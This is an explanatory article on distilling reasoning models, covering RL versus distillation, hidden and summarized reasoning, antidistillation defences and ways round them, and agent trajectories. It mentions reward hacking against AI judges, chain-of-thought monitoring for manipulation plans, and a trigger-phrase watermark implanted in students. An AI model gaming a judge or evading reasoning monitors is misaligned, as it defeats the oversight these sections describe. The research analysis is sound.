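The OpenThoughts student also improved on tests that its makers had set aside until the end. Its score rose from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, and from 16.3% to 51.7% on a set of recent programming problems. But its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. That drop fits the 2023 finding that fine-tuning adds little factual knowledge, although the questions may be too hard for a small model.

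DeepSeek also tried RL without a teacher on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps of RL on maths, code and science, it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the student trained on R1's output. The student therefore scored about 26 points higher than the RL model and 46 points higher than the untrained model, and RL used far more computation than distillation. Javaheri and colleagues later found that RL usually beat distillation when both used the same small set of questions, but DeepSeek's student had the advantage of 800,000 samples from a 671-billion-parameter model.

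### Why a worked solution teaches more than an answer

Muennighoff and colleagues tested s1 on AIME problems, including one about a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four counters from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The task is to find how many stack sizes up to 2,024 allow Bob to force a win.

The answer is 809. A student model that trains on this number alone learns to raise the probability of "809" after this question. It cannot work out the answer in the single step it has before writing, so the easiest way to fit the example is to memorize the answer, which does not help it solve other problems.

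The trace works through small cases and shows that the player to move loses with 2, 5, 7, 10 or 12 counters. It then gives the pattern, multiples of five and multiples of five plus two, and counts 404 of the first kind and 405 of the second. Each step follows from the text before it, so the student can learn to predict it. The steps, such as trying small cases or splitting a count in two, also work on other problems. At test time the student writes out its own steps and can use every intermediate result in the next step, so it also learns to spend more computation on a hard problem.

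A polished solution leaves out much of the reasoning behind it. DeepSeek suggests that human-written solutions are often poor training material because they omit the checking and reconsidering that went into them. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that training on a small number of teacher examples beat RL from the same base model, and that the distilled students more often tried several approaches and kept track of what they did and did not understand.

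Zhang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of answers with reasoning traces, because they held the student model and the questions fixed. Their Qwen student lost about 10 points on MATH500 after training on answers alone, but they suspect that Alibaba had already tuned the model for that test, so almost any further training might have lowered its score.

Wrong answers in the training data mattered surprisingly little. Only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set were correct by the researchers' own check, and they kept the rest on purpose to teach the process of reasoning. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of removing bad answers, but none clearly beat keeping everything. A rival that trains on traces may therefore not need to check them, and a model's frequent errors on hard problems do little to protect its seller from copying.

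A weaker model can produce better training material. In tests with 31,600 examples, models trained on QwQ-32B's output averaged 71.6% on maths, while those trained on R1's output averaged 64.8%, even though R1 was the stronger model overall. Sellers that hide their best model's reasoning but show a cheaper model's reasoning could still be giving away the more useful training material.

### Whether the students already had the ability

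A thousand examples seem far too few to teach a model competition mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model already had the ability, because its pretraining data contained large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning only activated it. If so, the seller of the teacher model gave away very little, because the student model's skill came from its own developer's pretraining.

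Some evidence supports this. Training on all 59,000 examples raised s1's AIME score only from 50.0% to 53.3%, a gain of one problem, and took 394 processor hours instead of 7. DeepSeek also found many answers generated by OpenAI models among the web pages it used for pretraining, so a base model may have learned from other companies' systems before anyone deliberately distils those systems into it.

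If an ability is already present, the untrained model should sometimes solve the problem given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which measures the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They found that RL made models much more likely to succeed on the first try, but that the untrained models caught up and overtook them when both had many tries. On one maths benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model could solve about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. RL had made existing abilities more reliable but had lost a few of them. Distillation, by contrast, enabled student models to solve problems they could not solve before.

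Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, investigated what made the difference. They trained a small student only on the teacher's solutions to questions the student could already get right at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy rose, but the range of problems it could solve did not widen. DeepSeek's publicly released student improved on both, which Kim and colleagues attribute to new knowledge in R1's samples. That is plausible, though DeepSeek's student was also trained on far more examples.

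Another of their experiments counts against the idea that a student needs only a little training to bring out abilities it already has. They trained a small Qwen maths model on its own correct solutions, and its MATH500 score barely moved, from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead used solutions written by a copy of the same model that had gone through RL, the score rose to 74.2%, close to the copy's own 74.8%. The student could already produce correct solutions, but training on the copy's better-written ones raised its score about 11 points more. In this small model, text alone passed on almost all of the improvement from RL.

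The student's size also matters. Bespoke Labs, an AI company, published 17,000 traces from R1. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on them scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, according to Muennighoff and colleagues. Guha and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter student scored 14.3%, no better than the 15.0% the model scored without this training. Their own 7-billion-parameter student reached 69.0%, but it had about 70 times as many examples, and better chosen ones. The larger model seems to have already had most of what the smaller one had to learn.

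Researchers still disagree about whether RL extends what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) lists studies on both sides, including some in which longer and more carefully controlled RL did. For distillation, the evidence suggests that both accounts are partly right. A capable student model needs few traces and could get them from almost any reasoning model, so a single seller can do little to stop this distillation. A student that is weaker or lacks the relevant knowledge needs hundreds of thousands of examples, so limits on access may matter.

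### Chat subscriptions compared with API access

A rival can get the same text from a chat assistant as from an API. The main difference is how quickly the rival can collect it. An API can answer thousands of requests at once, while a person typing into a chat website might get one answer a minute. At that rate, collecting 1,000 examples, the size of the s1 dataset, would take about 17 hours, and Alpaca's 52,000 would take about 870 hours. The 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years without a break.

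Muennighoff and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to test Gemini, their teacher model. Its API kept returning an error on the test questions, so they entered the 30 AIME problems into Gemini's website by hand. They left out MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, which together have 698 questions.

An API customer also has more control than a chat user. It can set the model's instructions, temperature and maximum answer length, and ask the same question many times. Guha and colleagues took 16 answers to each question, which let them build a large dataset from a limited stock of good questions. In a chat product, the company adds its own instructions ahead of the user's text and can change them or the underlying model without telling anyone.

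These obstacles slow a determined rival but don't stop it. Software can operate a website, and a rival can open many accounts, although unusual traffic may get them closed. Interconnects noted that Anthropic did not say in its February 2026 statement whether the developers it accused had used the API, the chat app or its coding agent. A company worried enough about distillation could offer its best models only through its own products, but Interconnects did not expect any leading lab to give up its API soon. Even then, one patient person could collect 1,000 examples, though choosing them well is harder without the full pool of 59,000 to pick from. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 at random, their student model scored 36.7% on AIME instead of 50.0%.

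Shared transcripts narrow the gap in volume without any access to the product. Millions of people use chat assistants and some post the results, so Vicuna's developers could gather 70,000 conversations that other people had paid for or typed in. Published datasets do the same. Guha and colleagues released 1.2 million examples that anyone can use without querying the teacher model again.

A rival who relies on shared conversations can't choose the questions, however. The public ChatGPT conversations lowered LLaMA's score on Natural Questions, while the 6,000 targeted questions raised it. The conversations people choose to post may include very little about the particular skill a rival wants. Hard scientific problems with long worked solutions, for example, are presumably much rarer there than requests for help with an email.

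### How a verdict becomes a reward

Anyone who can ask a model for answers can also ask it to judge answers. A verdict alone contains no worked solution for a student model to imitate, but a rival can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The method DeepSeek used for R1 shows how this works. For each question the model writes a group of attempts, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Training then uses the advantage

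$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, which makes it more likely in future, and each wrong one has about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to reinforce, and the model learns nothing from the question.

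DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Simple programs could check both, so DeepSeek did not need a teacher model to provide the rewards. Such programs cannot judge whether an explanation is clear or an essay is good.

For tasks like these, DeepSeek used its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, as the judge. It showed V3 two answers to the same prompt and asked which was better. It did this four times per pair, randomising the order of the answers because such judges tend to favour an answer for its position. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference, which took at least 264,000 judgements to collect, and used them to train a reward model that gives any answer a score. The reward model could then score any number of answers without further calls to V3.

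A rival could do the same with a commercial model as the judge, and according to Anthropic, DeepSeek later gave Claude grading tasks of this kind. Training a reward model would be much cheaper than paying for a judgement on every attempt. Judging all 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training run would have taken about 20 times as many judgements as training a reward model. Using a reward model would also be easier to arrange, since the rival could collect the judgements in advance instead of waiting for the seller's API during training.

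R1's last stage of training combined this reward with automatic checks on maths and code. Its score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 75.6% to 92.3%, while its maths scores hardly changed. But ArenaHard also relies on an AI judge, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format when it collected V3's preference data. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write answers that AI judges rate highly.

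Reward hacking is the main limit on verdicts as a source of capability. A model that trains against a judge for long enough finds answers that score well without being good. For this reason, DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the final 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage. A rival that buys verdicts faces the same problem, and must also pay to generate all the answers being judged.

Verdicts can also help before training begins, when there is no risk of reward hacking. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, rate the difficulty of programming questions, and they kept the hardest. Their student model did about 6% better than one trained on randomly chosen questions, even though GPT-4o-mini wrote none of the solutions.

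## Reasoning that is hidden, summarized or altered

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, it showed users the answers and a model-written summary of the reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. Google and Anthropic later switched to summaries too. R1 and s1 showed how much a student model can learn from open reasoning traces. Experiments in 2026 suggest that hiding traces keeps less from rivals than those results would imply, partly because answers and summaries still contain a lot, and partly because free models offer similar material.

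### Why companies hide reasoning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post announcing the model, gives user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons for hiding the model's reasoning. On monitoring, it argues that a company can check the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as plans to manipulate the user, only if the model writes it freely. OpenAI therefore did not want to train the model to keep its reasoning within company policy, and it hid the reasoning because it did not want users to see it without that training.

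This does not quite justify hiding the raw reasoning, because a company could show it with a warning and never train on users' reactions to it. Competitive advantage is the more straightforward reason. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, OpenAI wanted to keep other developers from training smaller models on the reasoning.

Google still showed the reasoning of Gemini Flash Thinking when Muennighoff and colleagues collected its traces for s1 (published in early 2025). By the end of 2025, Google's API returned summaries instead. Anthropic has summarized reasoning since Claude 4, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). It is less clear how much these two companies did this to hinder rivals. Javaheri and colleagues treat summaries as a defence against distillation,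 but Zhang and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know whether the companies designed them for that. Summaries can also stop a model from leaking memorized passwords or a customer's private information through its reasoning.

A summary can be fairly long. Zhang and colleagues found a median of 592 tokens for GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, which is roughly a quarter of the length of the hidden reasoning. Customers still pay for the hidden tokens, and the API reports how many there were. On one problem about vectors, the summary described a plan to compute two vectors, set up a proportion and solve the equations, but it gave no results. The final answer then showed the algebra and the result, $k=-1/3$. A buyer who never sees the hidden reasoning may therefore still get a short worked solution.

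### Rebuilding the reasoning

A rival does not need the original reasoning trace if another one trains a student model equally well. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to take a question, an answer and a summary, and write a long reasoning trace connecting them. The training examples came from an open reasoning model, whose full traces anyone can collect. The researchers then bought answers and summaries for 10,000 questions from GPT-5.4 mini for $173.28, less than two cents a question. They reconstructed a trace for each question and fine-tuned student models on the results.

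There were two helpers. One was R1 itself, and the other was a model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The students were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Besides MATH500, the tests were JEEBench, which has physics, chemistry and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The Qwen student's scores, in percent, were:

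| Training material | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Reconstructed traces, R1 as helper | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| Reconstructed traces, weak helper | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| Weak helper's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |

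Training on reconstructed traces raised the student's JEEBench score from 27.6% with answers alone to 43.7%, but the student got the same score when it trained on R1's traces and saw nothing from GPT-5.4 mini. A rival with R1 would have gained nothing on this test by paying for the closed model. It would have gained 3.8 points on MATH500 and lost 4.3 on programming. The Llama student did worse with reconstructed traces than with R1's own on both MATH500 (52.4% against 59.6%) and JEEBench (19.9% against 23.8%).

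R1 was an unusually strong helper. It scored 87.1% on JEEBench, while the closed model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 85.1% and so had little to add. With the weak helper, reconstruction beat the helper's own traces by 11.9 points on JEEBench. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is most useful when the closed model is much stronger than anything the rival has. That is plausible, but 11.9 points overstates the benefit, because training on the weak helper's own traces made the student worse. Reconstruction left the student 3.3 points above its score before training.

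The near-zero scores for answers and summaries probably understate how much summaries can teach. A student that trains on text announcing steps may learn to announce steps without carrying them out. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from training a small Llama model on reasoning text from three commercial models. Summaries improved the model less than fuller reasoning did, but the gain was still useful. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems at primary-school level, the reasoning text raised its score from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Much of that gain presumably came from learning how to present an answer, since Javaheri and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 0.8% in one setup and 21.1% in another. On a harder maths test, students trained on the reasoning text scored between 12% and 16%, compared with 11% for one trained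 on plain questions and answers.

Zhang and colleagues also used R1 as the closed model so that they could compare reconstructed traces with the real ones. With the weak helper's reconstructions, the Qwen student scored 36.3% on JEEBench, about halfway from its untrained score to the 43.7% it reached with real traces. When they withheld the summaries as well as the traces, it scored only 29.7%, barely more than without training. So for a rival with a weak helper, most of the benefit came from the summaries. But the weak helper had learned to reason from R1, so this test may have been easier than copying an unrelated model.

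The students improved little at programming under any condition. Even R1's own traces raised the Qwen student's score by only 4.3 points, and the Llama student's score fell from 13.1% to 9.8%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the students picked up a style of reasoning that suits maths but not code. The format of the training material seems to have mattered a lot, because changing it alone raised the Llama student's score from 20.7% to 51.2% on a test of short Python functions.

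More queries helped, though with diminishing returns. The Qwen student scored 38.8% on JEEBench after 5,000 queries, 43.7% after 10,000 and 44.5% after 15,000. At these prices, the last 5,000 queries would have cost about $87 and raised the score by less than one point.

### What reinforcement learning does to the gap

Zhang and colleagues tested their students straight after distillation, but a serious competitor would then train them with RL. Javaheri and colleagues argue that the RL step makes imperfect traces much more valuable, because distillation only has to get the student to succeed sometimes.

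Suppose real traces raise a student's success rate on a hard problem to 8%, and rougher, reconstructed traces raise it to 5%. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is then 74% with the real traces and 56% with the reconstructed ones. Both students earn rewards often, and with enough further training they may reach a similar level.

A more formal version of the argument starts from what each kind of training penalizes. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimizes, on average, the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence:

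$$D(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}) = \sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{p_{\text{student}}(y)}$$

The sum becomes large if the student gives a very low probability to something the teacher often writes. A student can avoid this by spreading its probability over everything the teacher might write, even if some of it ends up on wrong answers. RL instead rewards the student for concentrating on any answers that work, and doesn't penalize it for neglecting other correct ones. Javaheri and colleagues speculate that this is why distillation improves pass@k more than RL does, while RL improves plain accuracy more.

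The main test used an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL, so that both full traces and summaries were available. The summaries described each step and gave key results but left out the full derivations. A small Llama model with no RL training expanded them into longer solutions. The student, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, did worse after distillation on expanded summaries than on full traces, but after RL the difference on the two harder maths tests had essentially disappeared.

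Researchers have sometimes recovered the hidden traces themselves, which allowed the same comparison for two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Again, students trained on expanded summaries did about as well after RL as students trained on full traces. Javaheri and colleagues also checked whether the gains came from the model that expanded the summaries. Solutions that this model wrote without seeing any summaries gave the student no advantage over RL alone, so the useful information must have come from the summaries and answers.

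This is better evidence of a leak than the reconstruction study provides, but it covers a narrow case. All the students had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and all the tests were in mathematics. The questions also needed little reasoning from the commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a median of 175 hidden tokens per question, too few for a summary to leave out much, while R1's traces in the reconstruction study averaged 6,130.

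The gain from distillation was also small. With the open teacher, RL alone brought the student to 14.8% on MATH500, and distillation on full traces followed by RL brought it to 19.4%. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone shifts a score of that size by almost two points, so the summaries could have been somewhat worse than full traces without anyone noticing. A small gap did appear when Javaheri and colleagues put the students through a second round of distillation and RL with harder questions. Students could evidently learn most of what full traces teach about short maths problems from summaries alone. They might well learn a smaller share from summaries of a long proof or a day's work on a program.

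### Altering the trace so that it teaches badly

A company could also show its reasoning but change it, so that customers can still follow it and students learn little from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed doing this while the model writes. The company doesn't know which student a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It works out which small change to the stand-in's parameters would make it worse at, say, mathematics, and saves a copy with that change. For every token $v$ that the teacher might write next, it then compares the two:

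$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p_{\text{worse copy}}(v) - \log p_{\text{stand-in}}(v)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the change. A token has a high $\hat\Delta$ if the worse copy is more likely to write it than the original stand-in. A student that trains on such tokens should drift towards the worse copy. The teacher therefore favours them when it draws the next token:

$$q(v) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,e^{\lambda\hat\Delta(v)}$$

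$\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher would normally write one token with 60% probability and another with 40%, and $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The second token's probability rises to 64%. A nonsense token that the teacher would write once in 10,000 times stays rare even if its $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is also 1, so at moderate strength the text should remain sensible.

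In their tests, Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as the teacher, a Qwen model as the stand-in and a Llama model as the student. They could make the student worse than it had been before distillation while the teacher still solved 70% of GSM8K problems. Raising the teacher's temperature had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

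But this teacher scores about 87% without the defence, so at 70% an honest customer would see the share of wrong answers rise from about 13% to 30%. The text also gets worse. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) shows traces that end in random tokens or begin sensibly and then repeat one character. Allouah and colleagues found a trace in which the word "raid" took over a problem about airplane seats.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* also gives a clue to which parts of a trace are worth protecting. Its own defence alters the sentences in which the model backtracks or changes direction. This damaged students far more than altering the same amount of text at random, which suggests that students learn a good deal from seeing how a model recovers from a mistake.

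### Students that choose what to learn from

Savani and colleagues assumed that a rival would train on every trace equally. Allouah and colleagues instead treat distillation as a game between a teacher and a student that can pick the best traces. Let $v(x,y)$ be the value to the student of answer $y$ to question $x$. The teacher wants to keep the average value low without changing its outputs too much, and the student wants to get the most out of whatever the teacher releases:

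$$\min_{\text{teacher}}\;\max_{\text{student}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,v(x,y)\,]$$

The student's best reply is to weight each trace in proportion to $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the trace's value, and the teacher's is to multiply the probability of each output by $e^{-\lambda v}$. Here $\eta$ and $\lambda$ depend on how far the student can shift its weights and the teacher its probabilities. Antidistillation sampling approximates the teacher's reply, with value defined as how much a trace would improve the stand-in.

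Allouah and colleagues also derive a cheaper defence, called product of experts, by defining value as the difference between how likely the teacher and the stand-in are to write something:

$$q(v) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}(v)^{1-\gamma}\;p_{\text{stand-in}}(v)^{\gamma}$$

If the teacher gives a token 80%, the stand-in gives it 5%, and both put the rest on one alternative, a $\gamma$ of 0.65 reduces the token's probability to about 19%. This makes the output less likely to contain tokens that only a strong model would write. The table gives GSM8K results for a student that treats all traces equally and one that weights them by value.

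| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, weighted by value | Time to write a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowers accuracy by 5 points for honest users and by 23 for a rival whose student trains on every trace. If the student weights its traces, the rival loses only about 5 points, the same as honest users, who also wait almost three times as long. Product of experts lowers accuracy by about 6 points for users and about 7 for a rival. The pattern was similar on the harder MATH test, but no student scored above 16% there, so the defences had less to protect. These figures are a lower limit on what a rival could get, because the student could only reweight traces it already had and could not ask new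 questions.

Product of experts leaves more readable traces than antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how easily a person could check the steps, and product of experts got more high scores. A human rater, who did not know which teacher had written which trace, mostly agreed with the ratings on a sample of 30. But the defence may reduce quality more for a stronger model. Both models in these tests could do primary-school maths, so the teacher could write more like the stand-in and still solve the problems. A customer with a hard research problem is presumably paying for steps that a small model would never take.

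The rival's resources and access also matter. Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by how many questions it has, how many times it can query the teacher, and what the API lets it see and control. Earlier tests of antidistillation sampling usually gave the rival one query per question and no chance to clean up the text. When Libon and colleagues only removed the repetitive passages that the defence produces, the student again did better than it had before distillation, at every strength of the defence that left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

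They also propose a way to decide how many queries a fair test should allow. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces honest users to ask again when an answer is wrong. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user needs $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, attempts per question on average. A rival with the study's 5,231 questions should therefore be allowed at least 7,500 queries. When the defence was at its stronger settings, students with a budget set this way came close to the score they would have reached without it. At weaker settings, two queries per question were almost enough to reach that score. It seems hard to inconvenience rivals without inconveniencing customers in the same proportion.

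A seemingly minor API feature can also undo the defence by letting customers write the beginning of the model's response. DeepSeek's API offers this feature, and earlier Claude models did too. With it, students gained about 5 more points, because a sensible opening made the rest of the trace less noisy. Anthropic removed the feature with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Developers had used it for ordinary purposes, such as keeping answers in a fixed format.

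### Whether the damage survives reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues trained students on traces from antidistillation sampling, then trained them further with RL. They used two defence levels, low and mild, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30% of its normal value, respectively. The figures are the students' average scores on three maths tests after RL.

| Traces used before RL | Qwen student, 0.5 billion parameters | Llama student, 3 billion parameters |
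|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 40.6% | 27.9% |
| Low defence | 40.8% | 22.3% |
| Mild defence | 41.3% | 21.4% |

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, a mild defence lowered the Qwen student's score from 38.0% to 30.7% before RL, and RL removed the whole difference. This recovery gives little support to the title's claim, because the student scored almost as well with RL alone. Unaltered traces had hardly helped it, so on average there was no benefit for the defence to block. On one of the three tests, the teacher did add about 2.5 points, and the student kept this gain under the low and mild defences.

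The teacher added 3.6 points to the Llama student's score, but the defence removed that gain and left the student with a lower score than RL alone would have given it. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the method can sometimes work, but they suspect that the student was just learning from a worse teacher. They also think no company would accept even a 10% loss of accuracy. That objection seems more persuasive than the claim that RL breaks the defence, because the evidence for that claim comes from one very small student.

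### Rewriting the trace afterwards

A company can change the trace after the model has finished, so that the change doesn't interfere with the model's reasoning. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite each trace to make it less useful for training a student model. They refined the second model's instructions by training small students on the rewritten traces and keeping the instructions that reduced the students' performance most. The best version reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%. On GSM8K, a Llama student's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%.

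The defence also improved the product because the second model, which had 120 billion parameters compared with the teacher's 7 billion, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A company that wants to protect its best model has no better one to correct it, so it would probably not get this improvement.

The other half of the result also looks different now that Allouah and colleagues have examined the GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues released. Rewriting had mostly deleted the reasoning, cutting the median length from 240 words to 2 and leaving 72% of the traces with five words or fewer. A student trained on these examples learns to answer without any working, and small models do badly at maths that way.

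Ma and colleagues tried to defeat their own defence by paraphrasing the rewritten traces and by giving extra weight to the informative steps, but both methods made the students worse. The traces had so little text left that neither method could recover much. Reconstruction might do better because it needs only the questions and the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues make this point about altered reasoning in general, but nobody seems to have tried their method on these traces.

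Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to hide a watermark, which may help to prove copying but does not prevent it. In 10% of the traces, the second model inserted a secret association between a trigger phrase and a response. A student trained on the traces learned the association, so the company could test a suspect model by giving it the trigger. The researchers ran 100 trials on each of three student models, with 20 randomly chosen test questions per trial. They detected the watermark in at least 99% of trials when the student had trained on marked traces, and raised a false alarm in at most 2% when the model had not been distilled. Teacher and student accuracy hardly fell. The watermark survived paraphrasing and filtering, but it is unknown whether it would survive reconstruction of the traces.

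### What honest users lose

OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. This helps customers, but it also lets rivals collect some of what OpenAI is hiding.

Customers who only want a correct result lose little, since hiding the reasoning trace does not make the result less accurate. Anyone who has to check the work loses more. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that hidden reasoning made o1 less transparent than earlier models and might make it less valuable for some applications. For example, an engineer who gets a wrong estimate cannot look through the trace for the faulty assumption, and the summary may not mention it.

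Hiding the reasoning also inconveniences developers. A reasoning model works best in a long conversation if its earlier reasoning is included in the input, but customers can't send back text they never received. OpenAI's Responses API solves this by storing the reasoning on OpenAI's servers and adding it to the conversation there, so customers who want GPT-5 at full strength have to let OpenAI keep part of their conversation. Goedecke, a software engineer, doesn't object to the secrecy but finds it underhanded to advertise the API as faster and easier when its real purpose is to work around the hidden traces.

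These drawbacks are still easier to accept than those of altering the text, which lowers accuracy for everyone or fills the trace with nonsense. A trace that a customer cannot trust may also be worse than a summary. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), a newer proposal for altering a model's output, therefore requires defences to keep the teacher accurate and its traces fluent and usable.

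Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any change to individual responses can solve the problem. A researcher who asks for a proof and a rival who wants to train on it may send the same request, and a proof with missing steps is worse for both. Users would also tend to prefer a competitor's less protected model if it were more helpful. The paper therefore recommends looking for patterns across many queries, which leaves each answer intact. These patterns are hard to detect in real time when a rival spreads its requests over many accounts, and the companies seem to have recognized most campaigns so far only after they ended.

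## Agents that work with tools

In an agent, a program called the harness uses tools to carry out the language model's commands and returns the results, and the model then selects its next step. The customer pays for the finished work but often also gets the trajectory, the full record of the steps taken, and a rival can train a student model on that record. The Frontier Model Forum lists agentic coding and tool use among the common targets of distillation, and Anthropic named similar skills when it accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and MiniMax of the practice in February 2026.

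### What one coding task reveals

Suppose an online shop finds that its monthly report puts late-evening orders on the wrong day, and asks a coding agent to fix it. The work might go like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes a plan: find the code that assigns dates, reproduce the error, fix it | |
| 2 | Searches the program for "order_date" and opens two files | The contents of the files |
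| 3 | Runs the existing tests | All 212 pass, so none of them covers this error |
| 4 | Adds a test with an order placed at 11:30 p.m. in New York | The new test fails, as it should |
| 5 | Changes a shared function that reads order times | The new test passes, but two tests of the export module fail |
| 6 | Writes a few sentences about what went wrong | |
| 7 | Undoes the change and converts the time in the report instead | All 213 tests pass |
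| 8 | Delivers four changed lines and the new test | |

At step 6 the agent might write: "Both failures are in the export module. It calls the same function but expects times in UTC, so my change shifts every exported order by five hours. I'll undo the change and convert the time in the report instead, where it affects only the printed date. Then I'll rerun the whole test suite in case other code relies on the function."

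If the agent works on the shop's own computer and the seller alters nothing, the shop can save everything in this table. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines such a record as

$$\tau = (s, u, (a_0,o_0), (a_1,o_1), \ldots, (a_T,o_T))$$

where $s$ is the system message with the agent's standing instructions, $u$ is the task, and each action $a_t$ leads to an observation $o_t$, such as the output of a test. An action can include text as well as a command. Fine-tuning then works much as it does on a chat answer, except that the training program usually adjusts the student only on the actions:

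$$L = -\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log p_{\text{student}}(a_t \mid s, u, a_0, o_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

The student reads the observations but doesn't learn to write them, because they come from the shop's computer and not from the teacher.

Each step is therefore a separate example of what to do in a particular situation. Steps 5 to 7 are probably the most useful, since they show a plausible mistake, the evidence against it and the repair. The four changed lines at the end show none of this. Even a run that never succeeds can be worth keeping, because failed attempts may also show how a model diagnoses a problem and recovers from it (*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, 2026). A rival can also use the record to check the quality of the example, because the last test run shows whether the fix worked.

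Trajectories can be very long. *RepoEviAgent* (2026), a project that trains models to answer questions about large bodies of code, allows its teacher up to 250 turns per question. It discards trajectories longer than 256,000 tokens, and for students that can read less text, it splits or summarizes those above 128,000. A 256,000-token trajectory is about 40 times as long as the average reasoning trace from R1. But much of that text can be files and test output that the customer already had, so length is a poor measure of how much the teacher contributed.

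### Local and hosted agents

The model always runs on the seller's servers, but a local agent runs its commands on the customer's machine. To run a software test, for example, the seller has to send a command that the machine can execute, and the machine has to send back the output. The seller could encrypt the command in transit, but the customer's machine must decrypt it to run it. The seller can't paraphrase the command either, because that would change what it does. So the customer can always record the files opened, the commands, the errors and the edits, even if the seller hides the model's reasoning.

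Many customers also supply their own harness, which makes recording even easier. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) trained two Qwen students on records from four teacher models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The teachers all ran in Terminus-2, a harness that gives any model a single terminal inside an isolated container.

A hosted agent works on a copy of the customer's code on the seller's computers. In the example, the shop would upload its program, and the seller could return only the four changed lines and the new test. The seller might also show the steps in between as a convenience, but it doesn't have to.

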